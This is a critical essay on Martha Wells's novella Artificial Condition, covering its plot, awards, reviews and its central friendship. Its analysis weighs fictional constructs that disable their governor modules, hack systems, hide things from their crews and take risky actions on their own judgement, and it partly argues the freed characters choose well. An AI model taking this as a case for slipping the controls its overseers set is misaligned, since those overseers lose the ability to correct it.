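# Martha Wells's Artificial Condition and the alliance of Murderbot and ART

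## The book, its world and its story

*Artificial Condition* is a science fiction novella by the American writer Martha Wells and the second book in her Murderbot Diaries series. Its narrator is a hired guard, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that privately calls itself Murderbot. Some years before the story opens, it disabled the device its owner used to control it. It is travelling to a mine where it believes it once killed many people. It remembers almost nothing of the killings and wants to know whether it was to blame. On the way it meets a far more powerful mind, the artificial intelligence that runs a university's research ship, and names it ART, for Asshole Research Transport.

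Tor.com Publishing published *Artificial Condition* on 8 May 2018, and Pan Macmillan lists it at 160 pages. Wells's first novel had appeared in 1993, and most of her career has been in fantasy, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Wells, Martha*. The first Murderbot book, *All Systems Red*, came out in 2017. Two more novellas, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*, followed later in 2018 and complete the story that the first two begin. Publishers Weekly's *Platform Decay* review counts that book, published in May 2026, as the eighth adventure. Apple's streaming service adapted *All Systems Red* as a television series in 2025 and has renewed it for a second season.

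*Artificial Condition* won two of science fiction's three best-known awards for a novella and was a finalist for the third. It won the Locus Award in Seattle on 29 June 2019 (Locus, 2019) and the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on, in Dublin on 18 August (Hugo Awards, *2019 Hugo Awards Announced*). The Nebula, which is awarded by writers, went to Aliette de Bodard's *The Tea Master and the Detective* (SFWA, *2018 Nebula Awards*). De Bodard's novella was also one of the six Hugo finalists (Hugo Awards, *2019 Hugo Awards*), so the two groups of voters chose differently between the same two books. Two more Murderbot novellas, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*, received enough nominations to be Hugo finalists, which would have given the series half the places, but Wells declined both nominations.

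### The setting

Most of the series takes place in the Corporation Rim, a region of space that companies rule. Ships cross it through wormholes and dock at transit rings, which are stations with shopping malls, freight docks and heavy security. Nearly everyone uses the feed, a shared data network that carries news, entertainment, maps and private conversation. Humans connect to it through worn or implanted devices (a person with implants is called an augmented human), while machines connect directly. Murderbot also uses the feed to hack other people's cameras and weapons scanners. In the first chapter, it avoids detection largely by hacking one security system after another so that none registers that it walked past.

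Two kinds of artificial mind do much of the Rim's work. Bots are wholly mechanical and range from simple cargo haulers to ART. Constructs combine machine parts with cloned human tissue. A SecUnit, such as Murderbot, is a construct that a company builds and rents out as an armed guard. A ComfortUnit is an unarmed construct built to give sexual and other physical comfort. Every construct has a governor module, which punishes it for acts its owner has not approved. People call a construct rogue once the module no longer controls it.

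*Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018) gives cost as the reason for building guards intelligent enough to resent their job. The first designers wanted constructs about as smart as the duller bots. But a guard as simple as a hauler bot cannot run security by itself, so the company would have had to pay human supervisors. "So they made us smarter," Murderbot explains. "The anxiety and depression were side effects." Dr. Mensah, a scientist who once hired it, calls the arrangement a "hellish compromise."

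Despite this intelligence, constructs have no standing in the Rim and remain property. SecUnits travel to their contracts as cargo and wait between them in storage cubicles. Murderbot's owner, a company that insures expeditions and rents guards to them, usually stored it at a place it thought of only as The Station. In the opening pages, Murderbot learns from a news report that the station is called Port FreeCommerce. The narrator jokes, but such details show a fairly grim world. SF Encyclopedia similarly observes that the whole series is light in tone, although debt slavery is an accepted fact of life in it.

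### The story

In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot is guarding a survey team on an unsettled planet. It has already hacked its governor module but hides this by following orders, and it watches serials in its head as it works. The team, led by Mensah, comes from Preservation, an independent society outside the Rim. After the team loses contact with a neighbouring expedition, Murderbot investigates and finds everyone there dead. In the fighting that follows, a hostile SecUnit plugs a combat override module into the port in Murderbot's neck to give someone else control of it, but the scientists remove the module in time. They also discover that their guard is rogue and has a massacre on its record, and most of them decide to trust it anyway. The killers work for a company called GrayCris. Murderbot distracts them while the team signals for rescue, and it is nearly destroyed while shielding Mensah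 from an explosion. When it wakes, Mensah has bought it from the company that owned it and plans to take it home to Preservation, where it could live freely. Murderbot is grateful but wants to decide its own future, so it slips away on a cargo ship.

*Artificial Condition* begins on the next transit ring. Murderbot is walking through it disguised as an augmented human when it sees its own face in a news report, misidentified in the caption as somebody's bodyguard. Shaken, it wants to leave at once. It had planned to board an ordinary cargo transport, but a loading accident has drawn a crowd to the dock, so it settles for a research vessel that a university rents out for freight between missions. It offers the ship hundreds of hours of serials, books and music in exchange for passage, and the ship opens the hatch.

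The ship is ART, and it already knows that its passenger is a rogue SecUnit. After a frightening first exchange, the two come to terms by watching serials together. Murderbot explains that it wants to reach RaviHyral, the mining moon where the killings took place. It needs to learn whether it hacked its governor module and then killed its clients, or killed them through some malfunction and hacked the module afterwards. ART points out that they should first establish that the massacre happened. It searches accident records and finds 57 deaths at a small site called Ganaka Pit. The official register lists the cause as "equipment failure," and the current map of RaviHyral does not show the site.

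ART also doubts that the disguise will work, since miners see SecUnits every day and will know one by its build and its walk. It offers surgery. Murderbot resists, then gives in, and ART shortens its arms and legs, lets it grow body hair and disables the port in its neck. (ART also offers sex organs. Murderbot refuses.)

Murderbot needs a work voucher or a company pass to land on RaviHyral, so it takes a job. Calling itself Eden, after a character in its favourite serial, it becomes a security consultant to three young scientists named Rami, Maro and Tapan. They had been studying how to recognise materials left by alien civilisations when their employer, Tlacey Excavations, ended their contract and seized their data. The owner, Tlacey, now says they can have it back if they come in person. Murderbot thinks the trip could get them murdered, but accepts the job. On the way down, malware attacks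 their shuttle's navigation system, and ART takes control remotely and lands it. The scientists still insist on meeting Tlacey. She promises to hand over the data the next day, but soon afterwards three attackers with knives and batons come after the group. Murderbot knocks them out, and its clients finally agree to leave.

With the scientists apparently on a departing shuttle, Murderbot walks through disused tunnels to Ganaka Pit, so deep that it loses contact with ART. Security recordings there show that malware from a rival mine caused the massacre. When the connection returns, Murderbot learns that one of its clients, Tapan, has stayed behind because someone who works for Tlacey has privately offered to return the data. That night, while Tapan sleeps, Tlacey's ComfortUnit comes to the door of the room. It has recognised Murderbot but has not told Tlacey. It proposes that the two of them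 kill all the humans, and when Murderbot does not take this at face value, it leaves, saying "please help me."

Murderbot goes to the meeting in Tapan's place, 97 per cent certain that it is a trap, but the employee simply hands over the files. Meanwhile Tlacey has kidnapped Tapan from the shuttle that was to take her to safety. The ComfortUnit, on orders, leads Murderbot to Tlacey's own shuttle and plugs a combat override module into its neck as a condition of entry. The module has no effect because ART disabled the port, but Murderbot pretends to be under its control until it is inside. Then it gives ART a way into the shuttle's systems and attacks the guards. A guard in the next compartment has panicked at the noise and badly wounded Tapan. Murderbot kills Tlacey with its hands, uses her body as a shield and shoots the guard.

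ART treats Tapan in its medical bay, removes every trace of her and Murderbot from the shuttle, and sends the shuttle back to the moon. ART and Murderbot both recognise this plan from an episode of a serial. Murderbot disables the ComfortUnit's governor module and lets it go, with a warning not to hurt anyone. Tapan rejoins her friends with the data. Maro asks whether she may hug Murderbot, sees that it would hate this, and wraps her arms around herself instead. ART tells Murderbot to keep the communication device they have been using, in case they come within range of each other again, and sends a last message, "find your crew." Murderbot cannot think of a reply that would not sound sentimental, and goes off to download more serials for the next trip.

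### The first reviews

Reviewers in 2018 liked the book for different reasons, but they found least to praise in its villain. *Rich Horton Reviews Artificial Condition by Martha Wells and Twelve Tomorrows* (Horton, 2018), published in Locus, calls it "another very fun story" but observes drily that the mining company behaves as evil corporations in fiction always do. The complaint has some merit, since SuperSummary's study guide, *Artificial Condition*, points out that Wells never explains why Tlacey wants the data badly enough to kill for it. The guide defends the gap as a sign of how little Murderbot cares about her motives. That may be right, but it leaves Tlacey as little more than an obstacle.

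Critics disagreed about the pacing. Publishers Weekly's *Artificial Condition* (2018) found the shift from the first book's brisk adventure to "self-exploration" slightly disorienting, and remarked that Wells draws intensity from data dumps and narrates fights to the death matter-of-factly. The reviewer was still won over, above all by ART, described as a cross between HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*, and Mycroft, Sherlock Holmes's cleverer brother. In *Liz Bourke Reviews Artificial Condition and Rogue Protocol by Martha Wells*, published in the magazine Locus, Bourke judged the novella "perfectly paced" and compared its mood to noir. Her one discomfort was with calling a person "it," and she wrote "they" throughout while admitting that this overrode Murderbot's own choice.

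Bourke's second review of the book, *New Challenges for Murderbot* (2018), appeared in Tor.com, now Reactor, the online magazine attached to the book's publisher. Its praise therefore counts for a little less, but it contains the sharpest remark about how the story works. Bourke divides the book into two halves, the voyage with ART and the job on the moon, and says that Murderbot finds "no great revelation" at the scene of the massacre. Publishers Weekly had the same impression and thought this was intentional, since it saw Murderbot's real discovery as the attachments it never planned to form.

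The writer Anya Johanna DeNiro (2018) took that reading furthest in *Exploring the Perils and Triumphs of Queer Friendship When You're a Murderbot*, also published on Tor.com, that August. She drew on her experience as a trans woman and read the surgery as a story about passing. ART's blunt verdict that Murderbot still looks and moves like a SecUnit stung her most, because such advice is hardest to hear from a friend in a similar position who may well be right. She valued ART as an example of the difficult friend who turns out to be the reliable one.

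## The governor module and what its removal proves

Murderbot goes to RaviHyral because it is afraid it disabled its governor module in order to kill. If it did, the companies would be right to fear rogue SecUnits and to put the module in every construct they build.

### What the module does

The governor module punishes a SecUnit with a painful shock to the brain that can kill, according to the fan-written site TV Tropes. It forbids a long list of acts, many of which have little to do with safety. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021), a scholarly chapter on the device, collects examples from across the series. A SecUnit must speak respectfully to its clients, even when they are about to get themselves killed by accident, and must stay within a hundred metres of at least one of them. It may not hack anything unless a human tells it to. In "Compulsory," a 2018 short story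 set before the first book, Murderbot reckons that 93 per cent of its behaviour used to be under outside control.

*Artificial Condition* makes the same point in a single exchange. Early in the voyage, ART frightens Murderbot into silence and then tells it not to sulk. Murderbot answers that SecUnits don't sulk, because sulking would set off the governor module, and attaches some brief recordings from its own memory of how that felt. ART does not reply for about five minutes, then apologises for frightening it. Wells does not describe the pain here, so the reader can judge it only by ART's silence. Sulking harms nobody, and a device meant purely to stop killings would not need to punish it.

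Slocombe and Dennis distinguish between conceiving of an act, wanting to do it and doing it, and they conclude that the module interferes only with the doing. Their best evidence is Tlacey's ComfortUnit, which has a working module but still wants its owner dead and can tell Murderbot so. Tlacey knows it wants her dead but keeps it near her, apparently confident that it cannot act on the wish. The chapter points out that the limits are odd in places, since the same module lets the ComfortUnit ask someone else for help that could easily end in Tlacey's death. The module also failed to stop Murderbot from disabling it, which Wells doesn't explain and the plot doesn't require her to.

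A governor module punishes a SecUnit for wrong decisions but still lets it make its own. A combat override module, inserted in the neck port, gives someone else full control, turning the SecUnit into what *All Systems Red* calls a "gun puppet." Tlacey thinks she has one aboard her shuttle because she doesn't know that ART has altered Murderbot's port, and she is stunned when Murderbot swears at her. The malware at Ganaka Pit put nobody in control, and the SecUnits it infected attacked one another as well as the miners.

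### The case for keeping it

The owners' reasoning has to be pieced together from the way people in the Corporation Rim treat rogues. It goes roughly like this:

1. A SecUnit is able to kill the people around it.
2. Without a governor module, it would.
3. So the module keeps people safe.

The claim about ability is true, since SecUnits have weapons built into their arms. The claim about what a free one would do fits Murderbot badly. By the time it boards ART, it has been free of the module's control for more than 33,000 hours, nearly four years, and has spent as many of them as it could watching serials. "Compulsory" offers stronger evidence. A miner named Sekai is about to die in a shaft, and HubSystem, the computer that runs the site, orders Murderbot to stay where it is and leave the rescue to a safety bot that will arrive too late. Murderbot goes down after her, then tampers with HubSystem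 so that the rescue looks like an order. A SecUnit with a working module would have had to let her die or be punished for disobeying.

Still, the 33,000 hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because Murderbot spent almost all of them working as a company guard and hiding its freedom, and a dead client would have brought investigators. It says it has never before had long stretches of free time with nobody watching. When the book opens, it has been a free agent among humans for less than seven cycles (days). Some of its good behaviour may therefore have come from fear of being caught. Its rescue of Sekai is better evidence, because it risked exposure to help someone else.

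The evidence also relies on Murderbot's own account, and Slocombe and Dennis warn that it is not a very reliable narrator of its own mind. Murderbot may also not be typical of SecUnits. It says it disabled the module because it was horrified at having killed, and a SecUnit with that motive is about the least likely to kill again. Another SecUnit might have a different motive. Even Murderbot concedes, after its first fright aboard ART, that rogue SecUnits are "not exactly known for lying low," and that in the ship's place it would not have trusted itself.

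But that reputation is also weak evidence, because a rogue that behaves well gives people nothing to report. Murderbot did its job for years with a disabled governor module, and anyone who identified rogues by their crimes would have missed it.

Murderbot does kill when free, which is the most awkward fact for anyone who argues that a free SecUnit is harmless. Tlacey's death is hard to explain as simple self-defence. She had stopped reaching for her weapon and had handed over control of the ComfortUnit, so she was in effect a prisoner when Murderbot found Tapan bleeding and crushed Tlacey's windpipe. The armed guard beside Tapan was an immediate danger, but Tlacey no longer was. SuperSummary's guide attributes the killing to emotion rather than logic, which seems right.

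But SecUnits with working modules also kill when their owners want them to. GrayCris, the villain of the first book, uses constructs to commit murder, and Slocombe and Dennis take this to show that the module imposes its owner's ethics rather than any general ones. Tlacey's ComfortUnit brings malware to Murderbot and later leads it to the shuttle where Tapan is a hostage, all with its module working. The module protects people from a SecUnit only as far as the owner wants them protected, so the fair comparison is between a construct that uses violence on its own judgement and one that uses it on its owner's.

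Murderbot's own judgement seems to improve with practice. In *Platform Decay* (2026), according to SuperSummary's guide, it subdues seven wealthy humans who attack travellers for sport, and kills none of them. Afterwards it tells Farai, one of Mensah's spouses, that it had been prepared to kill them. According to Everything Is Better With Dragons' *Platform Decay, by Martha Wells* (2026), it now bases decisions on whether the humans with it will be traumatised, and it "barely kills anyone." This is restraint by the standards of a security guard in a war, since it also blows out an underwater window and floods a level where 22 armed soldiers are laying explosives.

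### What happened at Ganaka Pit

ART wanted to know whether the massacre had happened and, if it had, whether Murderbot had caused it or an outside influence had used Murderbot to cause it. ART also wanted to know who had benefited.

The abandoned site has ten SecUnit cubicles, all empty, and old security recordings show two technicians puzzling over strange code in their systems. A rival mining operation had sent the code to delay the site's shipment so that its own would reach the cargo transport first. The code was supposed to enter through an update for the site's ComfortUnits, spread to the hauler bots and shut them down for a while. Instead, it jumped from the ComfortUnits to SecSystem, the security computer, and from there infected the SecUnits, bots and drones, until everything that could move by itself "had lost its mind." Fifty-seven people died in what Murderbot calls sabotage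 rather than mass murder.

The code passed through the four ComfortUnits without affecting them. They had no weapons and no orders. They saw that the SecUnits were also fighting each other, worked out that SecSystem was the source, and decided to reset it by hand, but the SecUnits killed them first.

According to *All Systems Red*, the company then retrieved Murderbot, gave it a new governor module, and purged what it could of its memory, though a purge cannot reach the organic tissue in a SecUnit's head. Murderbot worked out the codes for the new module from specifications of company systems that it had once received in a download. It says it hacked the module "so that it wouldn't happen again." In her Reactor review, Bourke explains that Murderbot wanted to be sure it would at least have a choice next time.

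The malware most likely came first, followed by the killings, the installation of a new governor module, and Murderbot's hack of that module. This is nearly the reverse of what Murderbot feared, since it disabled the module to avoid killing again. Doing so may not even have addressed the cause, because Murderbot believed that its governor module had failed, whereas the malware had come in through the security system.

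The evidence favours the view that the massacre came before the hack, but doesn't prove it. The recordings settle the cause of the massacre, but the date of the hack depends on Murderbot's memory, which the company had tampered with. *Artificial Condition* puts the Ganaka Pit contract about 35,000 hours in the past and says Murderbot has been free for more than 33,000, which fits a hack some time after the massacre. But the first book had already given well over 35,000 hours since the hack, so Wells's figures are too loose to date anything. ART argues indirectly that if a hack had caused the killings, the company should have been checking the module ever since and would have found the current hack. This assumes the company was diligent. Slocombe and Dennis treat the order as confirmed, while Russ Allbery, who reviewed the book in 2019 and thought the order of events "rather important," found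 the investigation still somewhat unresolved at the end.

Ganaka Pit is a bad example of safety for the owners to cite, because the site was full of company equipment and none of its controls stopped the killing. A defender could fairly reply that network security failed there, and that governor modules can still be useful even if something once got around them. The massacre doesn't show how many deaths the modules prevent elsewhere. But it is no longer what Murderbot had taken it to be, the clearest case of a SecUnit that escaped its controls and then chose to kill.

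The ComfortUnits' deaths show that constructs can want to protect people without being told to. They don't show that removing a governor module is safe, because there is no sign that anyone had freed the ComfortUnits. ART calls the whole discovery good news, but Murderbot understandably feels awful, because it was still one of the machines that did the killing.

### The ComfortUnit that asked for help

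When Tlacey's ComfortUnit comes to the door a few hours later, Murderbot has to judge what it wants. Its proposal to kill all the humans sounds like something a human would say, perhaps Tlacey. Its hatred seems real, but not directed at all humans. ART thinks the ComfortUnit is probably telling the truth, because its governor module is on. But the ComfortUnit's plea for help comes inside a packet of malware, which Murderbot examines without opening.

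After Tlacey's death, Murderbot frees the ComfortUnit and threatens to hunt it down if it hurts anyone on the transit ring. ART had expected Murderbot to destroy it. Murderbot explains that it acted for the four ComfortUnits at Ganaka Pit, rather than for this one. Those four had "voluntarily walked into the meat grinder" to save whoever was left.

Slocombe and Dennis call the analogy illogical, and they point out that the warning covers only one transit ring and that Murderbot could not enforce a wider one. They have a point, since the courage of four dead ComfortUnits is not evidence of a fifth's character, and the strangers on that ring, who bear the risk, have no say in it.

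The release is easier to defend on grounds that Murderbot does not mention. The ComfortUnit had asked for help, and the one person it clearly wanted to kill was already dead. The alternatives were also poor. Murderbot had made Tlacey hand over control, so leaving the module working would have meant becoming the ComfortUnit's owner or letting another owner claim it. Destroying the ComfortUnit would have meant killing someone for what it might do, which is how the Rim treats rogue SecUnits. The release looks justified but risky, and *Artificial Condition* ends without showing how it turned out.

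### Three and the code

Wells returned to that gamble on a larger scale in *Platform Decay*. Three is a SecUnit formerly owned by the corporation Barish-Estranza. According to the Murderbot Wiki, a software copy of Murderbot met Three aboard a captured ship in *Network Effect* (2020), took pity on it instead of killing it, and gave it the code to break its governor module. In the new book, Three helps Murderbot get into a vast ring-shaped station around a planet. Three is then ordered to return to the shuttle, but it slips back into the station and gives the code to every SecUnit it can find. Murderbot and ART are both annoyed when Three admits this.

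Murderbot runs into one of the results, a newly freed SecUnit, while escorting Mensah's family, including a child, to safety. The SecUnit bursts through a crowd in a transit hub, and people flee. It contacts Murderbot, and Wells thinks it may have been trying to offer Murderbot the code. The Frumious Consortium's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* (2026) quotes the reply, in which Murderbot threatens to tear it apart if it spoils the rescue. Murderbot also sends its own code for fooling weapons scanners, taking over cameras and walking like a human, and advises it to find different clothes. This is bad-tempered but more practical than what Three did, because a SecUnit that has lost its module and still looks like a SecUnit will not stay free for long.

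Three is far less careful than Murderbot was with the ComfortUnit. Murderbot had spoken to the one it freed and had some idea what it wanted, whereas Three gives the code to anyone. A reader commenting on Dear Author's *Platform Decay (The Murderbot Diaries 8) by Martha Wells* wondered what will happen now that a bunch of SecUnits have it. That concern is justified, because one incident in which a crowd was frightened but not massacred is little evidence of how freed SecUnits will behave.

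Three at least helps with the problem of the single witness, because it is a second freed SecUnit and is nothing like the first. Winter Is Coming observes that it makes different choices, some of them questionable, out of boredom or curiosity. Wells told Wendell in *Exploring Platform Decay with Martha Wells*, a 2026 podcast interview, that Murderbot is too anxious to start a revolution and mostly wants a very easy job, while Three does plan this kind of thing. But she said Three started out not knowing what it wanted. Something that has lived under total control has never had to learn which ideas are good, she explained, so it gets an idea, acts on it, and then has to keep going.

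### Not knowing what it wants

Murderbot has a milder form of the same trouble. At the end of *All Systems Red* it describes itself as "one whole confused entity" with no idea what it wants to do. By the start of *Artificial Condition* it has noticed that the question exists, and that it cannot spend the rest of its life alone on cargo ships watching serials, though the idea appeals to it. Aboard ART, it patrols the empty corridors even though it has no clients and nobody to give it orders, a habit it knows it will have to get over. Its best guess about why the ship let it aboard is that ART may be like itself, and took an opportunity because there was one.

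Breaking the module removed a threat but did not give Murderbot a purpose. The owners imagined that a SecUnit had a settled wish to kill and that only the module stopped it. Murderbot had no settled wish except to be left alone with its shows, and even that turns out not to be enough. The trip to Ganaka Pit does not change this. In *Rogue Protocol*, the next book, Murderbot watches a bot called Miki chatting happily with humans who are fond of it. As SuperSummary describes the scene, Murderbot does not want to be in Miki's place, is angry that no human ever treated it that way, and still does not know what it does want.

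## How Murderbot and ART come to trust each other

When Murderbot boards ART for the 21-cycle trip to RaviHyral, it hopes to spend the time alone watching its serials, on a ship no more intelligent than the last one.

### Two unlike minds

ART runs a research ship for the University of Mihira and New Tideland, with teaching suites, a medical suite, and laboratories that can be removed to make room for cargo. Its work includes astronomy beyond the galaxy, so most of its processing power sits idle on a freight run. Ordinary transports communicate in images and strings of data, but ART talks. It has no organic tissue and no body apart from the ship and its drones. When they first meet, Murderbot wonders whether someone has hidden cloned brain tissue in ART, because it behaves more like a SecUnit than a bot.

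In a 2025 Scientific American interview, *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, Wells said that Murderbot relies on human neural tissue and so suffers from anxiety and depression as humans do, whereas ART does not. The university also made ART to work with humans as part of a team, which spared it much of what Murderbot went through. Wells liked an online description of ART as Skynet (the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films) if Skynet "was an academic with a family." ART does have a family, having grown up as the sibling of a human girl, Iris, who now serves in its crew. Wells had told Wendell in 2020 that the university starts its ships' minds as babies and raises them in households to avoid producing AI that wants to kill all humans.

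Upbringing probably explains the differences between Murderbot and ART better than Murderbot's organic tissue does. ART has no neurons but can still be badly upset. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the 2020 novel *Network Effect*, ART admits to Mensah's daughter Amena that it is not all right after its crew goes missing. Unlike Murderbot, ART has not belonged to people who hurt it.

### The voyage

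Murderbot could hack a transport to get aboard, but it prefers to ask. In the first chapter, it explains that spending weeks with a ship that doesn't want it there, or that only does because Murderbot tricked it, seems creepy. So it offers media in exchange for passage, as it did on the previous ship. It also falsely claims to be a free bot returning to its human guardian.

ART waits until the ship has left the dock to tell Murderbot that it was lucky nobody realised what it was. It identifies its passenger as a rogue SecUnit, prods it through the feed and warns it not to try any hacking. Then it lowers the wall around its own mind for a hundred-thousandth of a second, long enough for Murderbot to see that ART could crush its defences and strip out its memory, probably while also performing several brain operations and winning a game against the captain.

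Murderbot says "Okay," closes its feed and huddles in a chair. It has been shot so often that it stopped counting, but this is worse, because the inside of its head has been its own for nearly four years. It tries to think of ways to hurt ART back. It considers switching itself off until they arrive, but that would leave it helpless against the ship's drones. ART had some excuse for the display, since a hostile SecUnit could do a lot of damage inside a ship, but the warning alone might have been enough.

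After Murderbot sends ART the recordings of the governor module's punishments, ART's manner changes and it apologises. Murderbot doesn't believe the apology and assumes ART is playing with it. It helps that ART then goes back behind its wall and leaves Murderbot alone. Murderbot watches three old episodes of *Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, its favourite serial, before it is calm enough to consider the situation from ART's point of view.

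By then Murderbot has already kept its side of the bargain by giving ART the media it promised. But ART has to watch the serials through Murderbot's reactions to understand the emotions on screen, as a reader named jmsudar noted on the review site Cannonball Read in 2024. Murderbot's human tissue may make this possible. Križková, in a student thesis at Leiden University, argues that the mixture of parts in Wells's constructs lets them understand human behaviour better than a machine could. ART's difficulty with emotions is slightly odd because the ship grew up in a human family, though Wells described that background only later.

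ART could take the files by force, but it cannot force Murderbot to be the awake, interested and reasonably relaxed companion it needs. ART is also more easily upset than Murderbot. Murderbot likes the serial *Worldhoppers* because it is wildly inaccurate, but ART panics when a fictional ship's crew is in danger, and Murderbot has to calm it down. Bourke thinks ART's reactions to the shows first make Murderbot more comfortable around it.

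Murderbot and ART bicker even when they are comfortable together. At one point Murderbot shuts itself down for four hours, and when it restarts, ART calls this childish. Murderbot eventually gives in and tells ART about Ganaka Pit. Murderbot also argues that machines like them cannot be friends because human orders get in the way. SuperSummary's guide infers from this that such friendships do best with no humans around. No humans are aboard for most of the voyage, and Murderbot no longer has a working module to make it obey orders anyway.

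### The surgery

ART's power over Murderbot is greatest when it offers to operate. The ship is sealed and in transit, ART knows the secret that would get Murderbot seized as property, and the plan is to alter Murderbot's code as well as its limbs. Bourke writes that ART "pushes" Murderbot towards passing as human. Readers may reasonably wonder whether anyone can freely consent to an operation by someone who could kill them.

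ART's power to kill Murderbot doesn't settle whether Murderbot consented freely. Most people would say that surgical patients consent freely, even though the surgeon could kill them while they're unconscious, provided they could have refused without being punished. Murderbot couldn't leave until the ship docked, so the best evidence is what happened when it refused something.

In the third chapter of *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot refuses ART's offer to alter its body more than once, and tries other ways of blending in before it agrees. It turns down sex organs, and ART leaves them out. Murderbot itself asks for the change to its neck port. During the operation, ART has access to Murderbot's body and code, and keeps to what they agreed.

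Murderbot cannot know beforehand that ART will do so. It can judge ART only by ART's conduct on the voyage, which began with a threat. Murderbot wakes in intense pain, angry with itself for having let ART operate. DeNiro, in *Exploring the Perils and Triumphs of Queer Friendship When You're a Murderbot*, describes it as "desperate enough" to put its transition in ART's hands, and a choice made in desperation is less free.

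But Murderbot is desperate because in the Corporation Rim it is somebody's missing property. ART did not create that danger, and its offer gives Murderbot another way to deal with it. Murderbot also has reasons other than fear of ART for holding back. It worries that looking more human will make humans want to talk to it. Afterwards, looking in a mirror, it realises that it resisted because it would now be harder "to pretend to not be a person." The consent seems real to me, but only in the ordinary, limited way that consent is real when every alternative is bad.

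### The job and the parting

Once the ship docks, Murderbot can leave. It goes out to meet Rami, Maro and Tapan, finds an hour of conversation exhausting, and comes back to ART to watch serials. Its return is only modest evidence of friendship, since Murderbot also needs ART's help to reach the moon.

On RaviHyral, ART rescues the shuttle and also explains Tapan's behavior to Murderbot, who is furious that she decided to stay behind. In chapter seven, ART tells it that young humans can be impulsive. When Tapan curls up against Murderbot in the night, Murderbot finds this "deeply weird," but ART says that she is frightened and that Murderbot's presence reassures her. Murderbot stays put and raises its body temperature to keep her warm. ART, a ship that teaches students, would understand frightened young people better than a guard who has mostly been ordered to stand near clients.

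Murderbot shows its trust in ART most clearly aboard Tlacey's shuttle. ART can reach the shuttle's systems only through Murderbot, so Murderbot lets ART into its mind. On the first day of the voyage, it had been terrified that ART would break in. When Tapan later wakes in the medical bay, Murderbot tells her they are on a friend's ship. This is partly a cover story, since Murderbot is still hiding what it is, but it is also the first time Murderbot has called ART a friend when speaking to anyone else. Murderbot then tries to return the communication device, but ART makes Murderbot keep it.

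### Why ART helps

Allbery was delighted by ART but found it suspiciously useful. He observed that Murderbot had largely solved its own problems in *All Systems Red*, but that this time things would have gone far worse without a ship willing to use its power on Murderbot's behalf. He also found ART's motives unclear, because it takes significant risks for Murderbot "for no entirely understandable reason," and he hoped later books would explain them.

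Wells has more or less confirmed the first complaint. She told Wendell that in her early draft ART was a paragraph of backstory, in which a friendly transport had let Murderbot use its medical suite to look more human. She came to find the paragraph more interesting than the plot she was struggling with, but too flimsy to believe, so she returned the story to the space station and wrote the meeting as a scene. ART began as a solution to a plot problem, and although rewriting gave it a personality, it can still do nearly everything the plot needs.

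The 2018 book offers little to explain ART's motives beyond curiosity and a wish for company. Wells gave a fuller answer in *Rapport* (2025), a short story published by Reactor, told from Iris's point of view and set soon after *Artificial Condition*. ART, whose crew call it Peri, has been in a strange mood since its last cargo run. When Iris gets it to talk, it tells her that before Murderbot it had never met another machine intelligence with which it could feel this kind of rapport. It refuses even to try to get along with the other machine intelligences in its own department.

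ART also tells Iris that the meeting gave it "a better understanding of trauma," and the story has already shown this understanding in practice. One of the visitors, Dr. Ladsen, lived through a corporate takeover as a child and is plainly frightened. Iris asks ART to be nicer to him. She expects a snide reply, since ART is not known for sympathy towards adults it barely knows, but it agrees.

This better explains why ART kept helping Murderbot than why it opened the hatch, since their rapport came afterwards. Wells also wrote this answer seven years after *Artificial Condition*. *Network Effect* supplies another motive: ART's research is partly a cover for secret missions against the corporations. A ship with that mission would naturally help a runaway SecUnit, and the mission also explains why a teaching ship carries weapons. But it makes Allbery's question about risk harder to answer, because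 a ship with that much to hide has good reason to avoid fugitives.

Fantasy Reviews' *RAPPORT by Martha Wells (SHORT STORY REVIEW)* (2026) found Murderbot's influence on ART's behaviour interesting, and not all of that influence is gentle. ART could always decode other people's transmissions, but it had never managed to take over cameras or drones in places it didn't control. Now it shows Iris the dock behind her through the station's own cameras and uses a cargo hauler to knock down a drone following the crew. ART says only that it learned some techniques from "a source," so its crew don't yet know that Murderbot has made an already powerful mind more powerful.

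ART works hard to hide Murderbot's time aboard from its crew. When it offers them a design for tiny surveillance drones, Tarik, a former labour camp guard, recognises them as the kind that SecUnits use. ART acts insulted and cuts him off. Iris knows it is acting, because ART thinks too fast to jump to a wrong conclusion. It tells her that explaining would break a confidence, then admits that the confidence is its own. The admission is touching, but the crew's lives depend on secrecy, and they had a fair claim to know that a rogue SecUnit had been aboard. Iris advises ART to tell her fathers, who also serve in the crew, and ART concedes that she may have a point.

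Early in the story, the leader of the visiting team asks whether they can approach the station from outside without being caught. ART responds with a plan to blow it up, showing an animated diagram of the station breaking apart and an estimated casualty rate of 47 percent. Seth, one of Iris's fathers, tells ART to stop. ART argues that visitors who can't cope with it can't cope with hostile corporations either. The plan is probably a joke, since Iris always warns newcomers that ART will try to intimidate them. The station is also full of residents whom the new owners are evicting.

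### The kidnapping

In *Network Effect*, raiders carrying alien technology have seized ART's ship and its crew. The ship attacks a Preservation survey team that includes Amena, and Murderbot and Amena end up aboard. Murderbot finds the corridors intact and ART gone. According to SuperSummary, when Amena asks why Murderbot is upset, it blurts out that its friend is dead. It later finds a hidden copy of ART, locked behind a video file tagged "Eden," the name Murderbot used on RaviHyral. Murderbot runs the code, and ART comes back and confesses, "I sent them to kidnap you."

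ART had let the raiders think they could use Murderbot as a weapon, while counting on Murderbot to defeat them. Murderbot is furious, mainly because ART put Murderbot's humans in danger, and stops speaking to everyone. When Ratthi, one of the scientists from the first book, calls ART its friend, Murderbot offers "mutual administrative assistance" as a better term. ART demands an apology for being shouted at. They make peace later on a private channel. In the exchange, quoted by SuperSummary, Murderbot apologises for the name it called ART, and ART apologises for the kidnapping and for "potential collateral damage to your clients."

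Critics read the kidnapping in nearly opposite ways. Alex Brown, in Reactor's *Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), thinks ART did it because it trusts Murderbot more than anything else in the universe, not because Murderbot is a useful tool. SuperSummary compares ART to the corporations it opposes, because ART treats coercion as an unfortunate necessity. Brown is right about the trust, since ART staked its existence on Murderbot finding that file and knowing what to do with it. But ART also staked the lives of Amena and the others, who had never met it and had no say. ART had little chance to ask because raiders controlled its ship, which is a reasonable excuse for some of what it did, though the risk to them was no smaller.

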